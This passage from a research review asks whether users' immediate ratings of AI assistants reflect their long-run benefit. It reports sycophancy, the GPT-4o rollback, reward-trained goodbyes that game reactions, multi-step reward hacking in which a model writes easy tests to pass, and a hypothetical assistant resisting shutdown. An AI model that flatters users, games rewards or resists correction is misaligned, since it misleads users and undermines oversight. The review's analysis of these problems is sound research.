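| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | +13% | +13% |
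| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |

In the remaining experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants who received the supportive reply again felt more in the right (+43%) and were less willing to make amends (−21%). Being told that a person wrote the reply made no significant difference to either measure.

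Because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, the differences can't be due to people who like flattery choosing flattering assistants. Participants also didn't seem to notice the flattery. In the earlier version, Cheng and colleagues report that people described the supportive assistant as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Their high ratings therefore look more like the student's false belief about learning than like giving in to temptation.

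However, the experiments measured only intentions. Nobody checked whether the participants later apologised or whether their friendships suffered. Unwillingness to apologise is also harmful only if an apology is due. In the imagined disputes, the online community had decided that an apology was due. But for the real disputes, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some of the participants who felt they were in the right probably were.

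The live experiment also had no neutral group, and its critical assistant was condemning rather than balanced, with instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in conviction may therefore come from condemnation lowering it. The assistant's harshness also makes the ratings less alarming. The quality gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale, which implies that people still gave an assistant that condemned them about 5 out of 7. An assistant that tactfully raised the other person's point of view might lose much less, or nothing.

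### What happened afterwards

Studies of learning measure outcomes more directly, because researchers can take the assistant away and set a test. Liu and colleagues ran randomised experiments on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with an AI assistant, but after it was taken away they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone from the start. The sessions were short, so the experiments show that these harms can appear quickly, but not that they last.

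A user who noticed this loss could rate the assistant lower for it, but the high-school experiment by Bastani and colleagues suggests that many wouldn't notice it. The students who did worse in the exam after practising with unrestricted GPT-4 didn't report having learned less. This is the closest real case to the student with the June exam, because the students answered sincerely and still missed a loss that the researchers could measure. Still, a thumbs up may not reflect how much a student thinks she learned, since she might approve of a reply for other reasons.

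The divergence is weaker for personal advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran a randomised trial with more than 2,000 people in Britain (*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*). One group talked to GPT-4o for about 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group had a casual conversation with it. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of the advice group said they had followed the advice, but the group reported no lasting gain in well-being over the control group. A second randomised trial, by Kirk and others, tested sustained use and also found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological health, according to Sharma and colleagues.

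Following advice takes more effort than pressing a button, so it should be a better sign that people valued the advice. In this trial, though, following it was a weak indicator of whether people would end up happier. The lack of a gain doesn't mean the advice did harm. General well-being is also a crude measure over a few weeks, since good career advice might take a year to help.

### What happens when developers train on approval

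A small gap between users' ratings and what benefits them may matter little until a developer trains the assistant to earn higher ratings, which can widen the gap. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

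OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in its May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies but is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI didn't say how much each change had contributed, so we can't conclude from the incident that the thumbs ratings alone would have caused the problem.

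Before release, the standard automated tests looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial measured much the same immediate approval as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to expose the signal's faults. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' positive reactions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

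Users themselves reported the problem, though. Many people who might have enjoyed one flattering reply could see what was wrong after a few days of them. Their considered judgement revealed a problem that ratings of single replies had not, at least when the flattery was this blatant.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used this kind of signal more deliberately. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. These reactions correlated with users coming back later, so they seemed to contain some information about the longer run. They then trained an assistant on a mixture of this prediction and scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, love reactions rose by 28%. But when the prediction had too much weight, the assistant learned to end conversations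 with affectionate goodbyes, which attract hearts but don't help users.

Even a high correlation between ratings and benefit doesn't prevent this. Suppose a reply's rating is h + f, where h is how helpful the reply is and f is how flattering, and its long-run benefit to the user is h − f. Suppose also that in ordinary replies h and f are independent, with variances of 9 and 1. The covariance between rating and benefit is then 9 − 1 = 8, and rating and benefit each have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so their correlation is 0.8.

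Among ordinary replies, ratings are a good guide to benefit, because the better-rated of two replies is usually the more helpful. But training can produce replies unlike any in the original data. Once the assistant is as helpful as it can be, only flattery can raise its ratings further, and each point gained through flattery reduces the user's benefit by a point.

Sharma and colleagues tested milder optimisation pressure. They prepared 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that a reward model scored highest. Developers had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, not simply to predict users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Selecting from more replies did not clearly change the share of selected replies that were disempowering.

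This is better than one would expect from the users' thumbs ratings, but a reward model that served long-run preferences should have lowered the share. The language model that graded the replies was also inconsistent, and sometimes gave different grades to replies that differed only in a phrase like "but you know best". Picking the best of 32 replies is also a much weaker form of optimisation than training an assistant on the scores.

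### A stated goal against an immediate preference

In most of these studies, researchers have to assume what users want in the long run. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) instead specifies the goal in its test, *GoalPref-Bench*. Each of the 250 scenarios, written by GPT-4o, gives an imaginary user a long-term goal and an immediate preference that conflicts with it. One scenario contrasts extreme workout challenges with the gradual training that prevents injuries.

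One copy of the language model Qwen3 played the user and another played the assistant. The assistant was given the user's goal, the relevant facts, and the reasons for and against telling her what she wanted to hear. For ten rounds, the user asked for shortcuts and rejected any advice that required effort. After each round, another model judged whether the assistant had moved towards her immediate preference.

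It did so more often as the conversation went on. In Kelley and Riedl's statistical model, each extra round multiplied the odds by about 1.4. Giving the assistant a profile of the user, with her age, job and personality, made no significant difference. But when the user argued from her own experiences, feelings and relationships, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with impersonal objections. Both multipliers are approximate because the model also lets the effect of a round depend on how personal the conversation is.

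Personal information had a different effect on single replies. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models 250 requests for advice, with and without a user profile, and had a language model compare the replies. If the profile made no difference, each figure would be 50%. The reply written with the profile was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more tentative in 70%, but more accepting of how the user had framed her problem in only 27%. Having a profile seems to have made the models more likely to question the user's assumptions, while sustained personal pleading made one of them less resistant.

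Some of this yielding may be reasonable. A user who explains that she cares for a sick parent has given the assistant a good reason to change its plan, but the judge might still count the change as a failure. The benchmark has no human users or ratings, so it shows that an assistant can be talked out of serving a goal it knows about, but doesn't show that people would reward it for giving in. Because every scenario was written to contain a conflict, the benchmark also can't show how often real goals and preferences conflict.

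### How often do ratings mislead?

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term *alignment myopia* for a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment, with too little attention to later consequences. They argue that current training depends on the doubtful assumption that these preferences reliably indicate what will benefit users and society over time.

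They support this by reviewing research on four aspects of well-being: thinking, relationships, emotions, and a person's sense of identity and agency. For each, they contrast an immediate benefit that users are likely to reward with a possible later harm. For instance, an assistant can make work faster while its user's expertise fades. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of skill. An assistant can also relieve loneliness in the moment but leave a person less patient with friends who have needs of their own.

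Denton and colleagues want developers to treat the short and the long run as separate objectives, work out when the two conflict, and state openly whose welfare they are pursuing and over what period. They don't want developers to ignore immediate preferences or replace them with one fixed idea of the good life. They also doubt that commercial metrics will close the gap between the short and the long run. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on online platforms, moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users kept returning, but a harmful habit can also keep users returning.

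The review makes a convincing case that such conflicts exist, but it doesn't estimate how common they are. Many of the harms it describes are risks that other researchers have raised but haven't measured. It also relies partly on the studies by Sharma, Cheng and Liu and their colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Denton and colleagues themselves say that model behaviour is only one cause of these harms.

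Their review contains cases in which what helps in the short run also helps in the long run. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make a person more confident in the real one. AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness for people who already have a moderate social network. Well-designed tutoring can help students learn over longer periods, and the hints-only assistant in the study by Bastani and colleagues avoided the loss in exam scores. These findings show that an assistant can be useful now without doing harm later, but they don't show that users would rate the better design more highly.

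Immediate ratings and long-run outcomes probably agree even more often in everyday tasks, where the user learns almost at once whether a reply worked. If she asks for a formula that adds up a spreadsheet column, she can see whether the total is right and rate the reply accordingly, and often little else depends on it. But if she is training to be an accountant, being given the formula could mean she misses some practice, so we can't tell from the task alone whether her rating is a good guide.

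The direct evidence of divergence is thinner than the number of studies suggests, because they measured different things.

| Study | Random assignment | What people judged or did early on | What researchers measured later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | No | Thumbs up or down | Only signs of harm within the conversation |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Quality rating and wish to return | Nothing beyond intentions stated straight afterwards |
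| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | Practice with or without GPT-4 | Unassisted exam, and students' own sense of what they had learned |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Work with or without an assistant | Unaided performance and giving up, soon afterwards |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes | Conversation with GPT-4o | Whether people followed the advice, and well-being after two to three weeks |
| Kelley and Riedl | Simulated users | No human judgements | No human outcomes |

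The evidence that people approve of harmful replies comes mostly from the first two rows, where the harm is possible or intended. The evidence of measured harm comes from the experiments on learning, which provide less evidence about approval. People plausibly approve of replies that measurably harm them, since they can't mark an assistant down for a loss they don't notice, but this is an inference from combining the two kinds of evidence.

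These results make it likely that ratings mislead when a user is practising a skill she will later need to use without help, when she wants reassurance about a conflict or a belief, and when the consequences arrive long after she has rated. They don't support the claim that ratings are usually wrong. But even if ratings rarely mislead overall, that wouldn't be enough to make them a safe training target, because training an assistant to please users can make it flatter them more often.

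## Can later ratings and return visits correct the short-run signal?

In June, the student will know how her evenings with the assistant turned out. A developer who trained on her judgement then, or on her exam result, wouldn't have to rely on her foresight in January. But this evidence arrives late, after hundreds of replies have contributed to the outcome. Researchers have tried to address these problems by simulating the consequences, tracking whether users come back, predicting late outcomes from early ones, and saving scarce long-run data for a few broad decisions.

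### Rating a reply after its consequences

Someone who rates a reply immediately has to predict how things will turn out, and her prediction depends partly on what the assistant has just told her. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an assistant can therefore raise its ratings by making users more optimistic without making them better off. If a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, she expects to enjoy it even if that is false.

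Liang and colleagues' remedy is to collect *hindsight ratings*, which people give once they know the consequences. Instead of waiting for real consequences, they use a *world model*, a program that predicts them. The user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, the world model predicts the outcome, and the rater judges the assistant only after seeing that outcome. The assistant's claims can influence the decision, but they can't directly influence the predicted outcome as long as the world model doesn't see the conversation.

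In the main test, a customer chose among three products whose details only the assistant could see. Her utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase lacked a feature she required. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the world model. Training a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate judgements gave an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average customer utility of −0.71. Training it on hindsight judgements gave a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. The utility was still 0.12 when the small model served as its own world model.

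Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with help from one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
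| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that shoppers initially rated the two assistants almost equally, so those ratings would have given a developer no reason to choose the one that served shoppers better.

However, the experiment's consequences appeared much sooner than the June exam would. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, and in hindsight they learned only one fact about a product. This is a good test of whether the method discourages false claims, but not of whether it can handle slow consequences such as losing a skill. The world model has to predict those correctly. If it wrongly predicts that reading solutions prepares the student for the exam, the rater will see a predicted pass and reward the assistant for giving her solutions. The assistant can't manipulate the world model into making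 this mistake, but training will still favour replies for which the model predicts better consequences than will occur.

The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that an N-step simulation estimates the difference between two assistants with an error of at most g^(N+1)R/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor and R is the range of possible rewards per step. With R = 1 and N = 50, this bound is less than 0.05 at g = 0.9 but about 60 at g = 0.99, so a rater needs to see more of the future when the user gives more weight to later rewards.

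A rater can also miss what would have happened if the assistant had replied differently. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, one at $950 and the other at $770, but the assistant trained on hindsight mentions only the $950 one. The customer buys it and finds that it has the racks, so she has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the rater the details of every product, which would reveal this kind of omission.

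Luck causes a further problem when raters compare single outcomes. Suppose an assistant advises someone to skip a backup before updating her computer. Nine times out of ten, this saves her a little time, worth 1 point. Otherwise, she loses work worth 20 points. She loses 1.1 points on average, so making the backup, worth 0, is better. But under the noisy-choice rule, a rater who sees one outcome prefers the advice to skip the backup 73% of the time when it works and almost never when it fails, or about 66% of the time overall. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would give that advice a higher score than advice to make the backup. A simulation can avoid this by showing the rater several possible outcomes together.

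### Asking real users again

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected later judgements from people using assistants in everyday life. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts a user to rate a conversation when it ends. If it later detects an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a discussion of travel plans, it prompts her to rate the conversation again.

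Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and most of the conversations it captured were about homework. Participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the replies changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently told colleagues about it, then learned that the employer had repealed the policy.

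The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but changes on the other four scales, including accuracy and relevance, were not. With five independent tests, there is about a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing has changed, so this is weak evidence of a general decline. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't tell whether the later ratings were more accurate or reflected hindsight bias. The surveys may also have affected the ratings, since one participant said they had made her more sceptical of flattering replies.

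The study shows that developers can collect such ratings without waiting for a laboratory experiment. But two days is too short to learn much about an exam in June, and an email is only a rough sign that something relevant has happened.

### Why longer sessions can mean lower utility

Developers can observe behaviour without asking any questions, and the easiest behaviour to observe is how long people stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show why this measure can mislead even a platform that wants to help its users. In their model, a person with an impulsive self and a thoughtful self looks at posts or videos one after another. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay.

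The thoughtful self gains v from each item, on average, until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. The session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings her v − W per item. In the second, her thoughtful self wants to leave but her impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the phases gives

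expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the expected utility is negative, her thoughtful self doesn't visit at all. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

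A platform that sees sessions grow from 5 items to 9 can't tell whether the user's utility has risen to 9 or fallen to 1. If it keeps making the content harder to stop, sessions approach 10 items while her utility approaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user no better off than if she had stayed away. Session length rises steadily until p passes that point, when she abruptly quits the platform.

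Content that is harder to stop isn't always worse for her, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 to 2 + 0.8p in this example, her utility climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero near p = 0.9. Session length keeps rising with p, so the platform can't use it to find the p that is best for her.

An assistant that ends every reply by offering to do one more thing could lengthen conversations in the same way. The model doesn't transfer exactly, since it treats items as independent draws and each turn of a conversation builds on the last. But it gives a reason to look at whether a user comes at all, because her thoughtful self makes that decision, while her impulsive self controls when she leaves.

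### Inferring utility from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, uses return visits to estimate utility. It assumes that a session can bring a user back on impulse because it was hard to stop, or because it was useful, and that the first effect fades quickly while the second lasts longer.

They describe her visits with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. At any moment, her rate of visiting is a constant plus a contribution from each past session,

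a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s),

where s is the time since that session. The first term is the impulsive effect and the second is the useful one. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are how many extra visits each effect directly triggers on average, and b₁ and b₂ are how fast the effects fade, with b₁ larger than b₂.

Suppose b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, with time measured in days. A session that is mostly hard to stop might have a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a mostly useful one might have a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each triggers half a visit in total, so only the timing of those visits distinguishes them. Immediately afterwards, the first session raises her rate by 1.7 visits a day and the second by 0.8. A day later, the increases are 0.07 and 0.15.

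The program uses the features of every item and the times of the user's visits. It searches for the two sets of tastes, one impulsive and one considered, that make her pattern of visits most probable, then recommends items using only the considered tastes. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data determines both sets, provided their effects on her visits fade at different speeds and she sees varied content. The content she sees at a given time also must not depend on when she visited before. An assistant would often violate this condition, because its replies continue earlier conversations.

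Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated visits that followed their own model. Recommendations based on the estimated considered tastes achieved the highest possible utility. Recommendations based on both sets of tastes achieved only about half of it, even when the two conflicted slightly. When both effects faded equally fast, the method could not separate the tastes. One experiment used about a million sessions for a single user. Someone who opened an assistant ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

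More data wouldn't test the assumption that a lasting effect indicates utility. The student comes back every evening because she can't do the homework alone, and this effect lasts all term. If another assistant taught her algebra, she might use that one less by April. The program would then assign greater utility to the first assistant, although the second served her better. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. They expect the method to point in the right direction on average, citing evidence that people tend to return to services they find useful.

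### Predicting the long run from early measures

Even if a developer can measure the outcome itself, such as an exam result, they may not want to wait months to learn whether a new version of the assistant helps. Athey and colleagues' *surrogate index* uses past data to shorten the wait.

1. In records that include the final outcome Y, the analyst estimates how Y depends on early measures S and on background facts X. The index is this prediction, E[Y | S, X].
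2. The analyst then runs a short experiment, assigns people at random to the old or new version, and records S for each of them.
3. The estimated long-run effect is the average index under the new version minus the average under the old one.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, assignment to versions must be as good as random given the background facts (X). Second, the relation between the early measures (S) and the outcome (Y) must be the same in the experiment as in the past records. Third, once we know a person's S and X, knowing which version she used must not help us predict Y. This assumption, called *surrogacy*, means that the version can affect the outcome only through the early measures.

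An assistant that makes its user dependent on it violates surrogacy. Suppose that in past years, when students did their own homework, the average exam mark was 20 plus 0.6 times the homework mark. A new assistant supplies finished solutions and raises the average homework mark from 60 to 85, so the index predicts that the average exam mark will rise from 56 to 71. But the students no longer practise, and their average exam mark falls to 46. The prediction fails because the homework mark no longer reflects the students' own work. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern with unrestricted GPT-4, which improved students' practice results but worsened their exam results.

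This is a *surrogate paradox*, in which the early measure improves while the outcome gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a version in which short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls. Adding early measures can help, because they may capture more of the ways the assistant affects the outcome. In the example, a short quiz taken without the assistant in the second week would probably reveal the lost practice. But even measures that capture all of these ways can mislead if something unrecorded, such as ambition, raises both homework and exam marks. The index would then exaggerate how much an improvement in homework raises exam marks.

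The surrogate index has done well in commercial tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with the effects measured on day 63. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But of the changes that were clearly beneficial on day 63, the index identified 79% by one count and 65% by another. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index accurately estimated the effect on 18-month revenue from the first month of data. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice, so the extra modelling was worthwhile.

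These successes concern outcomes that companies already record. Zhang and colleagues predicted a measure's later value from its earlier values. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate". An assistant's developer could forecast use three months from now this way, but the forecast wouldn't show whether three months of use had helped anyone.

An assistant also keeps affecting its user after a two-week experiment ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) extends the method to such cases. It links predictions from one period to the next, then uses the last period's early measures to predict the outcome. Each link requires its own version of the surrogacy assumption, so the method would still miss a slow loss of skill that no early measure captures.

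### Using feedback on several timescales

Suppose a developer has ten million ratings of single replies but exam results for only a thousand students. The exam results are too few to show which replies helped, but they may be enough to choose between a few versions of the assistant. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) builds on this idea by using plentiful short-term data to narrow the options at a lower level, so that a higher level can learn from scarce long-term feedback.

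For example, the developer could use the ratings to train five versions that differ in how readily they give hints instead of solutions. If 200 students use each version and exam marks have a standard deviation of 15, the difference between two versions' averages has a standard error of 1.5 marks, so a difference of 5 marks would be fairly easy to detect. The developer could also choose different versions for different kinds of students, given enough results for each kind. But if all five versions hand over finished solutions, the developer can only use the exam results to find the least harmful one.

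In a *contextual bandit*, a program is given a situation, picks an action and receives feedback, but its action doesn't affect which situation comes next. The exam results reflect everything a version did to a student during the term, but the method doesn't plan for the effect on how much algebra she knows when the next term starts. The paper leaves such cases to future work. It reports good results in several domains, but its tests rely heavily on simulators because few public datasets record feedback on both timescales.

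*CollabLLM* (2025) uses a shorter timescale, the rest of the conversation. Its *multiturn-aware reward* scores a reply by simulating several ways the conversation might continue, scoring each whole conversation against the user's goal, and averaging the results. For the ambiguous request from earlier, the clarifying question scores higher than the guess because it leads to a better conversation.

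This also discourages stalling, because each conversation gets a single score and the expected answer counts only once. But the method depends on how realistic the simulated user is, and it doesn't measure anything that happens after the conversation. If the student's goal for the evening is to finish her homework, the finished solution still scores highest. To change that, a developer would have to include the exam in the goal or extend the simulation to June, which again requires a world model that can predict how people learn.

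### Habit and the later judge

People may return to a service from habit even when it does little for them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people whom researchers had induced to stop using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. A developer could run a similar test by paying some users to do without the assistant for a month and asking how they fared. This would be more informative than the number of visits, although users who have come to depend on the assistant might do badly without it at first, even if they would be better off in the long run. (Users who know that the assistant learns from their visits may also change their behaviour on purpose.)

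Later ratings don't have this problem with habit, but the person giving them may have changed. After a term of getting finished solutions from the assistant, the student may care less about mathematics than she did in January, and so forgive the assistant for her result. Liang and colleagues assume in their definitions that her preferences stay fixed and only her information improves, so their argument for hindsight doesn't cover an assistant that has changed what she wants.

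## Can the assistant rely on the user's own foresight?

A user who can foresee the consequences of a reply can judge it at once, before months with the assistant have changed what she wants. The assistant then doesn't need to infer her long-run preferences, because she has already taken them into account in judging the next step. A patient who wants to walk again approves of today's exercises for that reason, and a physiotherapist may serve her well by asking only what she thinks of today's session. (Her approval then measures the value of the session, not its immediate benefit.)

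### Acting on judgements of the next step

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, defends a view of this kind in Arbital's *Act based agents*. An *act-based* agent chooses its next action by considering how that action looks to its user, without pursuing a distant goal on her behalf. Christiano suggests that such an agent could do what the user would do in its place, do what she would most approve of, or serve her *instrumental* preferences, the things she wants now as means to something else.

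Christiano uses chess to show how narrow preferences differ from broader ones. A player choosing a move may want to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to have people respect his research team if he wins, and to live a fulfilling life. An act-based agent is guided by the preferences near the start of this list. Christiano says he doesn't know exactly where narrow preferences end, or which differences along the list matter.

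These short-term preferences differ from short-run utility, which leaves out later consequences. The player may get no pleasure from castling and prefer it only because it helps him win. The student with the June exam could find a hint tedious and still prefer it to a finished solution.

Christiano's main argument for act-based agents is that they tolerate errors. Even a program with a very vague understanding of people can predict that its user would disapprove of it killing her. A program that is roughly right about her would also ask her what to do and avoid manipulating her, and her answers would correct its remaining mistakes. By contrast, an assistant that adds up estimated utility over many turns can magnify a small mistake into a harmful plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, disputes this optimism. According to a comment by Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky's objection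 concerns how a program trained to predict humans would generalise.

The drawback of this tolerance is that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano thinks this is less limiting than it sounds. A user can consult other AI systems before she judges an action. She can also take days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds, or let people she trusts judge on her behalf. The student could ask a second assistant whether copying solutions will hurt her in June, or leave the decision to her teacher, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

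### The first move and the move after a long search

The student's judgement tonight may differ from the one she would reach with more thought. Christiano distinguishes *preferences as elicited*, what a person says or picks now, from *preferences on reflection*, what they would want after ample thought and information.

A participant in an online discussion of his work illustrated this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. AlphaZero's neural network generates an immediate suggestion for the next move, and the program then searches through many possible continuations before it plays. The network's suggestion is like a short-term preference as elicited, and the move chosen after a very long search is like a short-term preference on reflection. Both concern the next move, while the long-term preference is to win the game.

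Suppose the network suggests taking a pawn, but a long search shows that this wins 40% of the time and a quiet retreat wins 55%. An assistant that served the elicited preference would take the pawn, and one that served the preference on reflection would retreat. With unlimited search, the preference on reflection ranks moves by the true probability of winning after each. A shorter search gives a ranking somewhere between the network's initial ranking and that one.

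The student's elicited preference is for the finished solution. If she knew what copying would do to her exam result, and cared enough about it, on reflection she would prefer the hint. An assistant that served this preference would help her pass without having "pass the exam" as its own goal.

However, the assistant still has to work out what she would conclude. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of chess and an agreed definition of winning, but the assistant would have to predict how she learns and how much a failed exam matters to her. On reflection, she would rank replies by the value of the situations they lead to, and her choices in the moment aren't enough to determine that value. Asking only about the next step therefore requires much the same information as asking about her long-run preferences.

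Another participant worried that an assistant following "short-term preferences on reflection" would offer people junk food, because on reflection they do like the taste and avoid it only because of longer-term concerns. Christiano replied that he means preferences about what happens in the near future, and that a person may base these on consequences much further away. So if someone would turn down sweets for her health, turning them down is her short-term preference on reflection.

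He also doesn't claim that reflection is infallible. After long reflection a person might become selfish and reject the values she has now. He still thinks some idealised process of reflection is the best mechanism we can hope to find, because anything else that helped could become part of it.

### Would she know whether she was in control?

Christiano's usual examples of short-term preferences are staying in control, being well informed and acquiring resources. These help with almost any long-run goal, so an assistant could secure them for its user without knowing the user's goal.

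Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, objects that users can be wrong about what serves their long-term goals. A user may not realise that something is a valuable resource, and so have no short-term preference to get it. An argument from her AI may change her mind and leave her no longer in control, without her noticing. Dai also worries that an assistant limited to its user's understanding will fall behind if other AIs use a superhuman understanding of which steps lead to long-term goals.

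The student's case is an everyday version of the first problem. She is losing a resource, the ability to solve equations on her own. She doesn't notice, so she has no preference for an assistant that protects this ability.

In a related exchange with Dai, Christiano accepted that a user can't always tell whether she is in control. He took this as a reason to interpret her preferences as those she would have on reflection. On this reading, a user who wants to be in control wants what she would recognise as control if she understood her situation, even if she would now be satisfied with less. He added that his three designs are limited to their overseer's abilities, and that he sees them as steps in training a more capable system, in which other AIs help the overseer judge.

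This reply gives up some of the safety that made act-based agents attractive. Dai pointed out that an assistant serving preferences on reflection could act against what its user is doing now. If it concluded that she would want it to keep running, it might resist when she tried to switch it off. The assistant would also need to learn how she would want to reflect, and if it got that wrong, it could reach a wrong conclusion and defend it against her objections.

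Christiano thinks an assistant with a good understanding of people and well-calibrated confidence should be right on average when it departs from its user's current wishes. But he accepts that it may be safer to build AIs that always allow correction, even in cases where people, on reflection, would not want them to.

A homework assistant faces a milder form of the same risk. Suppose it withholds a solution because it thinks the student would, on reflection, want a hint, but she mastered this topic last year and the exercise is busywork. If it dismisses her protest as merely an elicited preference, it can't discover its mistake. It could instead tell her how it expects copying the solution to affect her result, then ask what she wants.

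### Rewarding forecasts instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way for an assistant to learn useful long plans from judgements of single steps. Training optimises only the current step, but the reward for it includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action a that maximises

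r(sᵢ, a) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where γ is the discount factor, E is an average over what may happen next, and the later rewards are ones that the agent actually collects during training. Under MONA, it learns to maximise

r_I(sᵢ, a) + r_A(sᵢ, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent's later rewards don't affect the reward for its current action.

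Suppose an assistant sets weekly quizzes for the student and earns reward when she scores well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it can learn to set easy quizzes, because the high marks that follow reinforce that choice. Under MONA, the overseer rewards the assistant when it sets each quiz, based on how useful they expect the quiz to be. Even if the overseer can't tell that a quiz is too easy, the assistant gets no extra reward for making it easy.

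Farquhar et al. call the behaviour that MONA discourages *multi-step reward hacking*, a strategy that earns high reward in a way the designers don't want and that needs at least two steps to work. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by convincing the overseer that the action will turn out well.

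They compared the two methods in three artificial tasks, giving both the same reward for each step.

- In a programming task, a language model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training produced tests that were trivially easy to pass, with code that scored well on them and badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did better on the separate set.
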